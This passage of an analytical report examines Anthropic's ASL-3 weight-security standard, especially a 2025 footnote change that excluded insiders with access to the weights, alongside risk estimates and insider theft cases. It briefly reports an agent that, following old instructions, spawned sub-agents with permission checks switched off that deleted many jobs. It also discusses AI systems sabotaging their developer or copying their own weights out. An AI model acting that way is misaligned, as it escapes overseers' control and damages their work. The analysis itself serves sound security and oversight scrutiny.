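The number of controls is the least informative of these details, because a hundred minor settings could matter less than one well-enforced limit on outgoing data. The report describes the four main measures as part of a set of more than 100 *new* controls, while the announcement published the same day refers to more than 100 *different* controls. Anthropic did not publish the full list.

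Staffing is easier to assess because the policy gives a figure. Anthropic expected the standard to require about 5–10% of employees in "security and security-adjacent work", and reported 5.2%, just inside that range. At that share, a company of 1,000 people would fall below 5% if it hired 41 people in other departments. Anthropic did not explain which jobs it counted as security-adjacent.

The company also holds four outside attestations or certifications:

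- **SOC 2 Type 2**, in which an auditor examines whether a company's stated controls operated over a period of time
- **ISO 27001**, an international standard for managing information security
- **ISO 42001**, a similar standard for managing AI systems
- **CSA STAR Level 2**, an independent assessment of cloud security

Outside auditors had to examine Anthropic for each of these certificates, so they are stronger evidence than the company's own assurances. But many ordinary software companies hold similar ones, which mainly concern whether a company manages its risks in an orderly way. None of them specifically tests whether someone could steal a frontier model.

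The ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic only to develop plans to audit its security and to share the findings with management. Anthropic expects these audits to include independent checks of the threat modelling, sample tests of whether the controls work, and attacks by leading experts. By May 2025, outside auditors had reviewed the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and made what Anthropic called "important suggestions". The company did not publish the suggestions or report the result of any audit of the controls in operation. It said it would keep hiring penetration testers, who attack a system with the owner's permission, and paying outsiders who report flaws.

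Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls. These include strong authentication, code review by more than one person, protections against insiders, logs for auditors, penetration testing and approval of access to deployed models. The requirement is essential because a copy of a model at a partner is as valuable to a thief as a copy at Anthropic. The report does not explain how Anthropic checks that its partners comply.

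### Exceptions and missing figures

Anthropic acknowledged that its first version of ASL-3 would "almost certainly not be perfect". In a list of planned improvements, the company wrote that it was still "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". An exception is permission to depart from a rule, often because the rule would stop necessary work, and a bypass is a way around the rule. Anthropic also wanted better information on whether it was resolving exceptions promptly, and it wanted to discover and treat risks sooner after they appeared.

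Every large organisation has exceptions to its security rules, and their importance depends on which systems they affect. An unapproved program on a laptop that cannot reach sensitive systems may do little harm, but exempting a server that holds the weights from the bandwidth limit would make the limit almost useless. Anthropic did not disclose how many exceptions it had or whether any affected the weights, so readers cannot tell whether they were a routine matter or a serious weakness.

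It would also help outsiders judge the controls to know the bandwidth limit, how many people can get access to the weights, and the result of an audit. Anthropic published none of these in May 2025. It has a good reason to keep the bandwidth limit secret, because an attacker could use it to plan how slowly to leak the weights. It has less reason to withhold the number of people with access, at least if it gave only a rough range. An auditor could also confirm that a theft would take longer than a stated number of days, without revealing the settings that slow it down.

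Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets out the company's plans for improving its safeguards. The public version omits details that could help attackers, but all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the complete version. Quite a large group therefore has the chance to notice a broken promise, although nearly all of them belong to the company or to bodies it created.

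### What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

Both of Anthropic's February 2026 documents list the same ten "notable" controls for weight security, including the bandwidth limit, two-party control and allowlisting. Most of the other seven had already appeared in May 2025, usually as a few words in a long list. Code review is not among the ten, though Anthropic discusses it elsewhere.

| Control | In May 2025 | In February 2026 |
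|---|---|---|
| Hardware security keys | Mentioned | Keys work only with specific sites, against fake login pages |
| Device authorisation | Mentioned | Only approved, Anthropic-managed devices can log in to systems containing weights |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Mentioned | Technical controls block writing weights outside the security perimeter |
| Time limits on sessions | Mentioned | Hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts |
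| Network segmentation | Mentioned | Separates more and less sensitive systems, to contain an intruder |
| Central monitoring | Mentioned | Automatic detection of unusual patterns across combined logs |
| Limits on where requests come from | Only "context-aware access controls" | Rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations |

The descriptions are clearer than those of 2025, but the hourly login is the only new control setting that includes a number. Anthropic also said that its earlier policies defined each standard by both a goal and a list of required controls, and that it had found the lists "overly rigid". A fixed list can force a company to keep an outdated measure when a better one exists, but outsiders can check a list item by item, which they cannot do with a general goal.

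Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. According to a security blogger's account, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report lists the same ten controls but redacts caveats on six of them, without identifying which six. Anthropic therefore considered caveats on at least six controls unsafe to publish. The redactions could mean that the controls had new problems, or only that the company described old ones more frankly in the private version.

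The August report also predicts that the controls will become harder to maintain. Anthropic keeps adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies in maturity, and each new site gives attackers another target. As the company makes it harder to misuse Claude or copy its abilities through the public service, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes two incidents in which other safeguards failed. In one, an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor automatically monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned of the agents from the damage, not from an alert. Nothing suggests that the weights were at risk,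 but a list of controls does not reveal gaps such as obsolete instructions and unmonitored users.

In the other, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Mythos Preview was exposed for about two weeks without the classifiers that block biological weapons content, and that Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip. Nobody took the weights, and Anthropic cut off the contractors' access within 90 minutes of finding out.

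## Which attackers did the standard cover, and what changed for insiders on 14 May?

The ASL-3 Security Standard covered attacks by criminals, terrorists, hacktivists and corporate spies, and until 14 May 2025 it also covered attacks by nearly all of Anthropic's own staff. After that date, Anthropic's rewritten footnote excluded employees who had access to systems that process model weights or could request it. These employees were the best placed to steal a model, and Anthropic did not say how many there were.

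### Attackers in scope and out of scope

Section 4.2 of the policy lists the attackers the standard covers. The lists are the same in versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, except for the footnote to "internal employees".

| Attacker | Covered? | Condition or stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists, who hack for a political cause | Yes | None |
| Criminal hacker groups and organised cybercrime groups | Yes | None |
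| Terrorist organisations | Yes | None |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes | None |
| Internal employees | Yes | With the exceptions in the footnote |
| State-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted methods | Yes | Only if they do not use novel attack chains |
| State-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic | No | The model should not meaningfully add to the harm they can do |
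| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing | No | Same reason |

The ten or so excluded groups can combine zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws the software's maker does not yet know about, into novel attack chains. An attack chain is a series of steps that together get an intruder to the target, and it is novel if defenders have not seen that combination before.

Anthropic left out the strongest attackers because it expected them to gain little from the model, not because they would be hard to stop. A state with its own weapons scientists should learn little from a model that mainly helps beginners. The policy makes this depend on "further testing", the same check Anthropic used to rule out CBRN-4 for Opus 4.

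The standard covers some attacks by states but not others, depending on the methods used. An intelligence service that sends the same fake login page to thousands of technology companies is in scope. If the same service singles out Anthropic and uses a zero-day attack, or recruits an Anthropic engineer, it is out of scope. Anthropic's security team may not know at first which kind of attack it is facing, so in practice it has to respond to both in the same way.

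The reason given for excluding states does not apply to ordinary employees. An engineer who copies the weights out of anger, or to sell them, has no weapons programme that would make the model redundant. Anthropic therefore needed a separate argument for excluding employees, and gave one in the changelog.

Other parts of version 2.2 still describe the standard more broadly than the footnote does. In the executive summary, Anthropic promises strong protection against "non-state attackers", and the table of thresholds refers to theft by "non-state adversaries". An employee acting alone is a non-state attacker in the ordinary sense, so someone who read only the summary would conclude that the standard covered every such employee.

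### The insider footnote before and after

The footnote is two sentences long in Anthropic's version 2.1 and four in version 2.2.

| Part of the footnote | Version 2.1 (31 March 2025) | Version 2.2 (14 May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic will put in place | "robust insider risk controls" | "robust controls" |
| The risk they must reduce | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Who is out of scope | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
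| Basic insider | No such term | Has neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights |
| Sophisticated insider | Not defined | Has persistent access to such systems, or can request time-limited access |
| Later improvements | Part of "our ASL-4 preparations" | Part of preparations for "higher security levels" |

Under version 2.1, the standard excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. Version 2.2 dropped the word "highly" and, more importantly, excluded insiders who met either condition.

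"Sophisticated" usually describes an attacker's skill, but in these definitions it describes the access that Anthropic has given someone. A researcher with no idea how to hide a theft is a sophisticated insider if the job comes with access to the right systems, while a skilled hacker in the sales department is a basic one.

The old promise to reduce "most insider risk" was vague because it referred to an amount of risk rather than particular people. Anthropic could perhaps have kept it even if one trusted administrator could still copy the weights. But the company could hardly have kept the promise without any defence against staff with access to the weights. These staff can bypass most of the weights' protections and probably account for much of the risk of employee theft.

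The last sentence of the footnote also became less specific. Version 2.1 tied further work on insiders to ASL-4, while version 2.2 mentions only "higher security levels", and neither gives a date.

Anthropic's version history called the revision minor, and for insiders working for a state, it mostly was. The main list in version 2.1 already excluded state programmes that target Anthropic through "insider compromise", whether or not the insider was highly sophisticated. The old footnote was therefore narrower than the list, and the new footnote removed the mismatch.

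The change was substantial for employees with no connection to a state. Version 2.1 did not exclude an engineer who acted alone, but version 2.2 did, because of the access the job required. The version history is correct that only the state-compromised group had been "explicitly excluded" before, but it understates the change, because Anthropic had promised in version 2.1 to deal with most of the risk from everyone else.

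Anthropic followed its procedure for publishing changes. It updated the public policy, recorded the difference in a changelog and posted a copy with the new wording marked. Greenblatt gave the company credit for this.

### Five people under both versions

The effect is easier to see with five invented people.

| Person | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| An office worker with no access to the relevant systems | Covered | Covered, as a basic insider |
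| An engineer who can request time-limited access | Covered | Excluded, though the definitions overlap |
| A researcher with standing access | Covered | Excluded |
| An employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service | Excluded if highly sophisticated; otherwise unclear | Excluded |
| An outsider using a stolen staff account | Covered, unless working for a state that targets Anthropic | Same, but unclear if the outsider has an employee's help |

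An office worker has a badge, a company laptop and colleagues who trust him, and he may know how the internal systems fit together. Unlike an insider who already has access, he must obtain it without permission, for instance by using a colleague's unlocked computer. The standard covers this, and the policy names "unauthorized elevation of privileges" among the risks Anthropic must address. But if he succeeds, he has access, so a literal reading of the footnote would make him a sophisticated insider at the moment of the theft. Anthropic surely meant access that it had granted, but the footnote does not include that condition.

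The engineer is a more serious problem for the definitions because she fits two of them. Between requests, she is a basic insider because she "does not have" persistent or time-limited access, and also a sophisticated insider because she can request it. Permission to reach the weights expires automatically, so people like her may spend most of their working time in both categories. Anthropic made its intent clear in the changelog, where it announced that the update excludes sophisticated insiders.

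Under the footnote, the standard is meant to protect against basic insiders and excludes sophisticated ones, which also leaves a small gap between the two groups. Suppose a manager arranges a week's access for a new colleague who is not allowed to request it himself. The colleague is not a basic insider, because he has time-limited access. He is not a sophisticated insider either, because he has no persistent access and cannot request access.

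The clearest case is the researcher with standing access, whom version 2.2 excluded from the standard and version 2.1 did not. He does not need a colleague's approval each time he uses the system, so he has more opportunity than the engineer to try something unnoticed.

Version 2.1 was unclear about whether the standard covered an employee recruited by a state programme. The footnote suggested that it did if she was not highly sophisticated, but the main list excluded the programme that had recruited her. Version 2.2 excluded all such employees, including office workers, whatever their skill or access.

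That exclusion makes little difference to Anthropic's daily work when the recruit has no access. The company usually cannot know that a foreign service has recruited someone, and a control that stops an ordinary office worker will often stop a spy too. The scope list determines which thefts Anthropic must show it can prevent, but its controls may well prevent others.

An outsider who steals an employee's account still counts as an outsider, so the standard covers him if he belongs to a cybercrime group, even when the account belongs to an engineer or researcher. Greenblatt doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against organised cybercrime without also meeting the old standard for insiders, because criminals commonly break in by taking over an employee's account and using its access.

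Protection against stolen accounts overlaps with protection against the accounts' owners, but Anthropic could have good protection against the first and poor protection against the second. An outsider has to defeat an engineer's hardware key or take over an approved device, and may behave in ways that monitoring software can recognise. The engineer has her own key and laptop, a believable reason for each request and colleagues who expect her to make it. If an intruder gained full control of her laptop while she was working, however, most of that difference would disappear, and Anthropic would need controls that also restrain the engineer.

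In a sixth case, a criminal gang bribes the engineer or threatens her family, and she copies the weights for it. Version 2.2 covers the gang but not the engineer, and it does not specify which of them counts as the attacker. Version 2.1 covered both, so there was no conflict.

Under a footnote in the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive decides how to read any passage that is "unintentionally ambiguous". These two people also decide whether Anthropic has met the standard. The company then aims to clarify the wording in its next update, which came nine months later. An outsider who found one of these gaps in 2025 could not have known how the company would interpret it.

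### Two-party control and the excluded group

Anyone who may ask for a second person's approval under two-party control "can request time-limited access" and so meets the definition of a sophisticated insider. One of Anthropic's four featured controls therefore applies mainly to employees whom the standard no longer covers.

Two-party control still helps meet the standard, because it also obstructs an outsider who has stolen an employee's account. Under the policy, Anthropic should also minimize and monitor access to the weights. The company therefore had good reason to keep two-party control after 14 May, and it did.

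Version 2.1 required Anthropic to consider whether an engineer with an approved request could copy the weights, and whether two engineers could help each other do it. After the revision to version 2.2, Anthropic could meet the standard even if it concluded that an engineer with an approved request would succeed, as long as a criminal who stole that engineer's account would fail.

In the simulated attacks that form part of Anthropic's audits, a tester who starts with an approved engineer's access is simulating someone the standard excludes. Anthropic may still order that test, and its non-binding plans of October 2024 included simulating "insider threat" scenarios. But a bad result would not by itself show that the company had fallen short of ASL-3.

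The revision also affects what staff can report as a breach. Under the policy, employees can tell the Responsible Scaling Officer anonymously if they think Anthropic is breaking its rules. An engineer who found in April 2025 that she could easily copy the weights of a model under ASL-3 would have had evidence of a breach. In June, the same discovery would have concerned a risk that the company had declared out of scope. Greenblatt pointed out that one of the easiest ways for security-minded employees to judge their company's defences is to imagine how they would steal the weights. The revision made that exercise less useful for holding Anthropic to its policy, at least for those who know the systems best.

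### How many employees did the revision exclude?

The number depends on what "systems that process model weights" means, and Anthropic did not define the phrase. The glossary in version 2.2 defines terms such as "effective compute" and "Safeguards Report", but not this one. The company also did not publish the number of people with access.

At its narrowest, the phrase could mean only systems from which someone can read or copy the weights. More broadly, it could include every server on which employees train, modify or run a model in ways that customers cannot. It must exclude the public service, which also uses the weights to produce answers, because otherwise every employee with a Claude account would absurdly count as a sophisticated insider.

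Greenblatt guessed that the phrase includes any way of working with the weights other than through a restricted interface that the company is very confident is secure. He had no inside figures, but he thought that on this reading the excluded group could be a large fraction of employees.

In a hypothetical company with 1,000 employees, 20 people might administer the machines that store the weights, while 400 researchers and engineers run experiments on servers that load them. The same policy wording would exclude 2% of the staff on the narrow reading of the footnote and about 40% on the broader one.

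Two of Anthropic's documents contain hints. The October 2024 plans describe research tools that work "without direct access to model weights". If most researchers use such tools, few of them could copy a model. But the tools still send work to a machine that processes the weights, and the footnote doesn't make clear whether using one counts as access to "systems".

The changelog for version 2.2 refers to a "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft", which suggests that Anthropic had a small group in mind. But that phrase describes people who might be able to steal the weights, while the footnote excludes people who have or can request access to them. If the company's controls are good, many employees with access would be unable to steal the weights, and the excluded group would be larger than the one the changelog describes.

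The phrase "can request" is also ambiguous. Some companies let any employee request access and reject most requests, while others let only people in certain jobs apply. If Anthropic let any employee apply, a literal reading would exclude the entire staff, including the office worker in the example. The company presumably meant people with a realistic chance of approval.

Each time Anthropic gives another employee the right to request access to the weights, the risk of theft rises slightly, but under this definition the number of insiders Anthropic must guard against falls by one. If every employee had that right, no basic insiders would remain and Anthropic would meet this part of the standard automatically. Anthropic is still expected to minimise access to the weights, but the policy sets no maximum number of people. The excluded group can therefore grow as the company hires, without any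 further change to the policy.

### From a list of measures to a result

The exemption for insiders grew in two stages. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, did not have one in its security commitments.

| Version | Aim of ASL-3 security | Insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Non-state attackers are unlikely to steal the weights, and states cannot do so "without significant expense" | Specific measures against insiders; no exemption |
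| 2.0 (October 2024) | High protection against most attackers | "Most insider risk"; exempts highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Same | Same |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Same | Basic insiders only; exempts sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones |

Version 1.0 already excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Its definition of non-state attackers named hacker groups, terrorists and industrial spies, and did not mention employees. Insiders appeared instead in an appendix of security measures. Several of these were aimed at people who work with the weights:

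- Programmes against insider threats should require "multi-party controls" and encourage staff to report risks.
- Employees should reach the weights indirectly, through managed interfaces, and not by downloading them.
- They must know that the company monitors what they do with the weights.
- A dedicated team of in-house attackers, with continuing access to designs and code, must support tests for insider threats.

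Two-party control is a form of the multi-party control on this list. Anthropic first committed to it as a measure against its own staff, and version 2.2 excluded the employees whom two-party control restrains most directly.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the list of safeguards with a required result, so that it could adapt its safeguards as it learned more about risks and defences. This change came in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which also added the lists of attackers and the exemption for highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders.

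The choice of attackers became far more important once the standard set only a result. Under version 1.0, Anthropic had promised multi-party controls regardless of which insiders it meant to stop, and it would have had to delete a named measure to drop that promise. Under the later standard, a control was necessary only if Anthropic needed it against an attacker on the list. Removing a group from the list therefore also removed the obligation to have any control that served only against that group. By May 2025, the company could remove a group by rewriting a footnote.

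However, the 2023 list was an incomplete and imprecise commitment. Anthropic called its entries "security themes" and promised a fuller list later. A company could have satisfied many of them on paper while leaving the weights poorly protected. Requiring a result is a sensible fix, but it protects against insiders only as far as the policy counts them as attackers.

Version 2.0 also dropped the aim of making theft expensive for states. Under version 1.0, Anthropic had promised some resistance even to the most capable attackers. From October 2024, the ASL-3 standard did not require protection against a state that specifically targeted the company.

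### Comparison with the RAND report

Anthropic based the 2023 measures on a forthcoming report from the research organisation RAND and consulted its authors. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024) published the final version as *Securing AI Model Weights*. Versions 2.0 to 2.2 of Anthropic's policy name the report first among the guidance the company should align with "where appropriate".

The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack model weights. It groups attackers by "operational capacity", the kind of operation they can carry out, from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. It then estimates how feasible each attack is for each category of attacker, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company that co-author Dan Lahav runs. The report also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and recommends preliminary protections that would roughly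 achieve each one.

RAND's SL3 and Anthropic's ASL-3 belong to different schemes. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms, while RAND's levels describe only security. A company therefore cannot claim SL3 merely because it has met ASL-3.

Under RAND's method, the feasibility of an attack depends on what the attacker is able to do, and an employee's existing access makes many attacks easier. The May footnote is unusual because Anthropic's definitions use that same access to decide which employees the standard can ignore. Excluding them could still be reasonable if theft by those employees would do little harm, but it cannot be justified by claiming that they are unlikely to succeed.

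RAND's newsletter highlighted several steps that AI companies could take immediately, including reducing the number of people authorised to access the weights, running insider threat programmes and hiring outsiders to simulate attacks. Anthropic's October 2024 plans contained versions of all of these, and included rewards for staff who report risks, manual monitoring of access to the weights, and fake weights as bait for intruders.

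The first of RAND's steps would also have extended the protection of version 2.2. An employee who loses both access and the right to request it becomes a basic insider, and the standard covers him again. If Anthropic had cut the number of people with access from 400 to 20, the standard would have covered 380 more employees without a change to the policy. It would still have excluded the remaining 20, whom an insider threat programme most needs to watch.

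## Do Anthropic's reasons for excluding insiders with access hold up?

Anthropic explained the May 2025 revision in one paragraph on the last page of the policy. Its reasons are fairly persuasive for the weapons threshold, CBRN-3, if a thief would keep the weights or share them with only a few people. They are much weaker for the AI research threshold, AI R&D-4, because a single careless or hostile organisation with a stolen model could do serious damage.

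### The argument in the changelog

Anthropic wrote that the dangers at these two thresholds "do not warrant protection" against sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. Its case for CBRN-3 has three premises:

- The danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards.
- A universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to give them such a model.
- Relatively few employees might be capable of stealing the weights, so they do not significantly affect the risk.

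At the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic mainly fears that AI systems acting on their own could sabotage the company from inside. Such sabotage generally doesn't depend on anyone stealing the weights.

On its own, the premise about jailbreaks could also justify excluding criminals and terrorists, since a jailbreak may be likelier than theft by either group. Yet Anthropic kept both groups in scope and still required ASL-3 security for CBRN-3. Only the claim about small numbers distinguishes insiders from these other attackers. The argument about sabotage has a similar problem, since the policy requires the ASL-3 Security Standard at AI R&D-4. If theft hardly matters at that threshold, it is unclear why Anthropic chose a standard meant to protect against it.

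Theft by insiders could still matter even if jailbreaks were the larger problem. Anthropic promises in its policy to keep risk at an acceptable level, and a less likely danger can exceed that level.

### A jailbreak and a theft compared

A rough way to test the weapons argument is to count "user-days", meaning days that one person has a model without safeguards. The expected number of user-days is the chance of the event, times the number of people who get access, times the days they keep it. All figures below are hypothetical.

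| Event | Chance in a year | People | Days | Expected user-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak | 20% | 500 | 14 | 1,400 |
| Theft, weights stay with a small group | 0.5% | 5 | 365 | 9 |
| Theft, weights spread | 0.5% | 5,000 | 365 | 9,125 |

The jailbreak and the theft are equally dangerous when the stolen model reaches about 770 people. If only five people have it, the jailbreak is about 150 times worse and Anthropic is clearly right. If 5,000 people get it, the theft is more than six times worse. The theft is therefore worse on average if the chance that the weights spread from five people to 5,000 is more than about 15%.

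The answer therefore depends on what the thief does next. Someone who sells the weights to a single company has good reason to keep them secret, because every further copy lowers the price and makes the thief more likely to be discovered. Someone who publishes them for a cause, or sells to a buyer who resells them, could spread them to thousands of people. Running a large model takes expensive servers, which would stop many amateurs who had only the file. But one person with a copy and enough hardware could offer access to everyone else.

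Greenblatt's reply on CBRN-3 was about this kind of spread, which can start with a thief who has no interest in weapons. He argued that as models become more valuable, more people will want to steal them for other reasons, and the weights could then spread widely. He thought the danger would grow as people found better ways to draw out a model's abilities.

Time also makes a large difference. The ASL-3 Deployment Standard requires Anthropic to find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough that they don't meaningfully help an attacker. If a fix took 90 days instead of 14, the jailbreak in the example would account for 9,000 user-days, almost as many as the widespread theft. Anthropic can speed up its fixes, but nobody can recall leaked weights. Over three years with 5,000 users, the stolen model would account for more than 27,000 expected user-days. It may add little by then if better models are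 freely available, though its users could also apply three years of improvements in prompting and fine-tuning.

Counting user-days also understates how serious theft is, because it weights all access equally, even though a thief escapes the monitoring and account closures that someone using a jailbreak still faces.

The difference grows as models approach the next threshold, CBRN-4, which Anthropic defines as the ability to enable a team with the skills of new biology PhDs to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. ASL-3 security has to suffice for models just below that threshold. Even five people with a model that strong could be extremely dangerous, so the number of users would be a poor measure of the risk.

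The theft may be too large to ignore even where the jailbreak is worse. With a 10% chance that the weights spread, the theft accounts for about 920 expected user-days, or 40% of the total, compared with 1,400 for the jailbreak.

### Small terrorist groups and the cost of controls

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave a fuller defence of the company's threat model in a later public exchange about theft by staff at cloud providers. For models at this level, he was mainly concerned about individuals and small groups of terrorists. Such people are unlikely to have a friend among Anthropic's engineers, and few could bribe one without someone noticing. An engineer who stole the weights for a rival company would add little to the danger he had in mind, unless the rival let the weights spread. He accepted that this kind of theft could matter more with more capable models.

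This is a reasonable account of the risk from Opus 4, but it supports weaker security than Anthropic promised. Karnofsky thought keeping out most opportunistic attackers would be enough, and that is almost exactly the stated aim of ASL-2. The ASL-3 standard is supposed to stop corporate espionage teams and organised cybercrime groups as well.

He added that a company has its own reasons to keep the group with access small and well vetted, so a formal requirement to guard against those insiders would add limited benefit. Anthropic would lose a great deal if a competitor got its weights, but its losses would be tiny compared with those from a pandemic. A company that considers only its own losses may therefore spend too little on preventing a theft that harms everyone else.

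Greenblatt conceded much of the weapons case. He had some sympathy for the view that security matters less at CBRN-3, and thought the revised standard might be defensible there. He guessed that current models with no safeguards would cause about 50,000 expected deaths a year, a figure that weights the size of possible disasters by their probability. He didn't regard that as an existential risk, and he thought temporarily weaker security for Opus 4 would not matter very much.

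He also accepted that strong security can slow research. A reply in the discussion after his criticism suggested that strict measures could require a randomly chosen colleague to inspect all the code and commands whenever someone worked directly with the weights, or could cut the company's offices and data centre off from the internet. Either measure would be a heavy burden on people who run experiments all day.

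The time spent on inspection depends on how many people's work has to be inspected. Suppose 400 researchers each perform two such operations a day, and a colleague takes 15 minutes to check each one. The checks would take 200 hours a day, the work of 25 full-time reviewers. If only 20 administrators performed these operations at the same rate, the checks would take ten hours a day, a little more than one person's working day.

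The defence that only a few employees can reach the weights conflicts with the defence that strict controls on them would seriously slow the company down. Controls on a few people would slow it very little. If the slowdown would be serious, many employees probably have access, and the changelog's claim about small numbers is doubtful.

The chance of theft also depends on how many people have access. Suppose each employee with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year. The yearly chance of theft is then 0.2% with 20 employees, 0.5% with 50 (the figure in the table), and about 4% with 400. At 4%, stolen weights would have to reach only about 100 people to match the jailbreak.

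### Stolen weights and AI research

Greenblatt disagreed most strongly about AI R&D-4, the threshold at which a model can do the whole job of a junior researcher. Such a model is also faster and cheaper than a person, and far better at some narrow tasks. Anyone running many copies could speed up AI research considerably, and Greenblatt guessed that a model just over the threshold would make it about 1.5 times as fast. If a hostile or less careful organisation stole such a model, it could reach dangerous capabilities sooner and might take fewer precautions when it did.

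Here it makes little difference whether the thief publishes the weights, because one organisation with enough computing power can do the damage. Comparing numbers of users therefore gives no reassurance, although it favoured Anthropic in the weapons case if the weights stayed with a few people.

ASL-3 security must also suffice for every model up to AI R&D-5, and the policy's appendix gives an idea of how powerful those models could be. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of leading models grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. It got this figure by multiplying three yearly gains:

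- 4.2 from more computing power
- 2.8 from better algorithms
- 3 from improvements after the main training, by an informal estimate

The AI R&D-5 threshold, two years of such progress in one, is therefore a gain of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. A model that produced a year and a half of progress in one year would yield a 207-fold gain and still need only ASL-3 security. If the supply of computing power grew no faster than usual, progress in the other two areas would have to run at about 2.6 times its usual pace before ASL-4 applied. Greenblatt put the threshold higher, at something like a fivefold acceleration of AI research, and warned that a company might be slow to measure it.

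Greenblatt considered this far too late. A rival company or a state would have an enormous incentive to steal such a model, and recruiting an engineer would be an obvious way to do it. He suggested that AI R&D-4 should probably trigger ASL-4 security, although he doubted that even ASL-4 would stop a determined state.

One could answer that other developers will soon have equally capable models, and that some will secure them badly or publish them. Greenblatt replied that the policy was meant to describe what would keep risk acceptable if every developer followed something similar. A separate provision of the policy allows Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protections and creates a serious risk for the world. Anthropic must then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. It did not cite this provision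 as a reason for the May revision.

Anthropic did cite the danger of sabotage by its own AI systems, which is a reason to have strong insider controls. An AI agent that helps researchers train models works on the same systems as they do, often with similar permissions. If it tried to copy the weights or alter another model, requiring a second person's approval and limiting outgoing data would restrain it much as they restrain an engineer. The policy's appendix also describes autonomous systems that earn money and use it to run copies of themselves. A system could not do that on outside servers unless its weights left Anthropic's systems.

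Anthropic deals with sabotage separately, in the written case about misaligned goals that it must produce at AI R&D-4. That case may include monitoring and other safeguards, so the company could still be protected against its own models despite the insider exclusion. But the policy does not specify which safeguards the case must include, and the case does not address theft by humans. This weakness had no effect in May 2025, because Anthropic had ruled out AI R&D-4 for Opus 4, but it would matter once a later model reached that threshold under the same rules.

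### Criminals who use an employee's account

Because accounts can be stolen, Greenblatt doubted that a company with weak defences against its own engineers could be highly protected against organised cybercrime. Anthropic did not discuss stolen accounts in the changelog.

The chance that a cybercrime group steals the weights is roughly the chance that it takes over a suitable account, times the chance that someone using the account can get the weights out. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 10% a year. If half the attempts from inside the account would succeed, the yearly chance of theft is 5%. If strong insider controls stop 19 attempts in 20, it falls to 0.5%. Anthropic could also reduce the risk by making accounts harder to take over, as its hardware keys do. But it would then depend heavily on one layer of defence, and a single new way around it could expose the weights.

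Intruders are easier to catch than employees, but many controls that stop a criminal using an engineer's account would also stop the engineer. If Anthropic has those controls, excluding engineers from the standard saved it little work. If it lacks them, its promise of high protection against organised cybercrime is hard to believe.

### Insiders who stole from AI developers

Employees have stolen valuable secrets from AI developers, though none of the public cases described here clearly involved model weights. The best documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded confidential files from Google's network to his personal cloud account, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer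 for training models. Prosecutors put the number of files at more than 1,000 in a 2025 indictment, while Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports a figure of more than 500 from the trial.

Ding was pursuing business in China at the same time. A young technology company there offered him a job as chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting it, an intern used Ding's Google badge to make it look as though he was at the office.

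A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He ruled that prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison.

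The dispute over espionage shows how hard it can be to tell whether an insider is working for a state. Prosecutors could not establish that Ding was, even after an investigation and an 11-day trial. The US government continued to treat the case as a matter of foreign policy, and in October 2026 it imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

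Elon Musk's xAI made similar accusations against Xuechen Li, an engineer who had helped train its Grok models. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage in July 2025, around the time he accepted a job at OpenAI. The company alleges that he renamed and compressed the files, deleted his browser history and system logs, and later admitted the theft in a handwritten document with his lawyer present. It lists model weights among its secrets, but its account of the copying mentions only confidential information and "cutting-edge AI technologies".

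Li was one of xAI's first 20 or so engineers and had access to components across all its technology, so he belonged to the kind of small, trusted group that Anthropic argues is a minor risk. xAI reports that, like Anthropic, it checked employees' backgrounds, trained them in security and held a SOC 2 Type 2 attestation, but these measures did not prevent the alleged copying.

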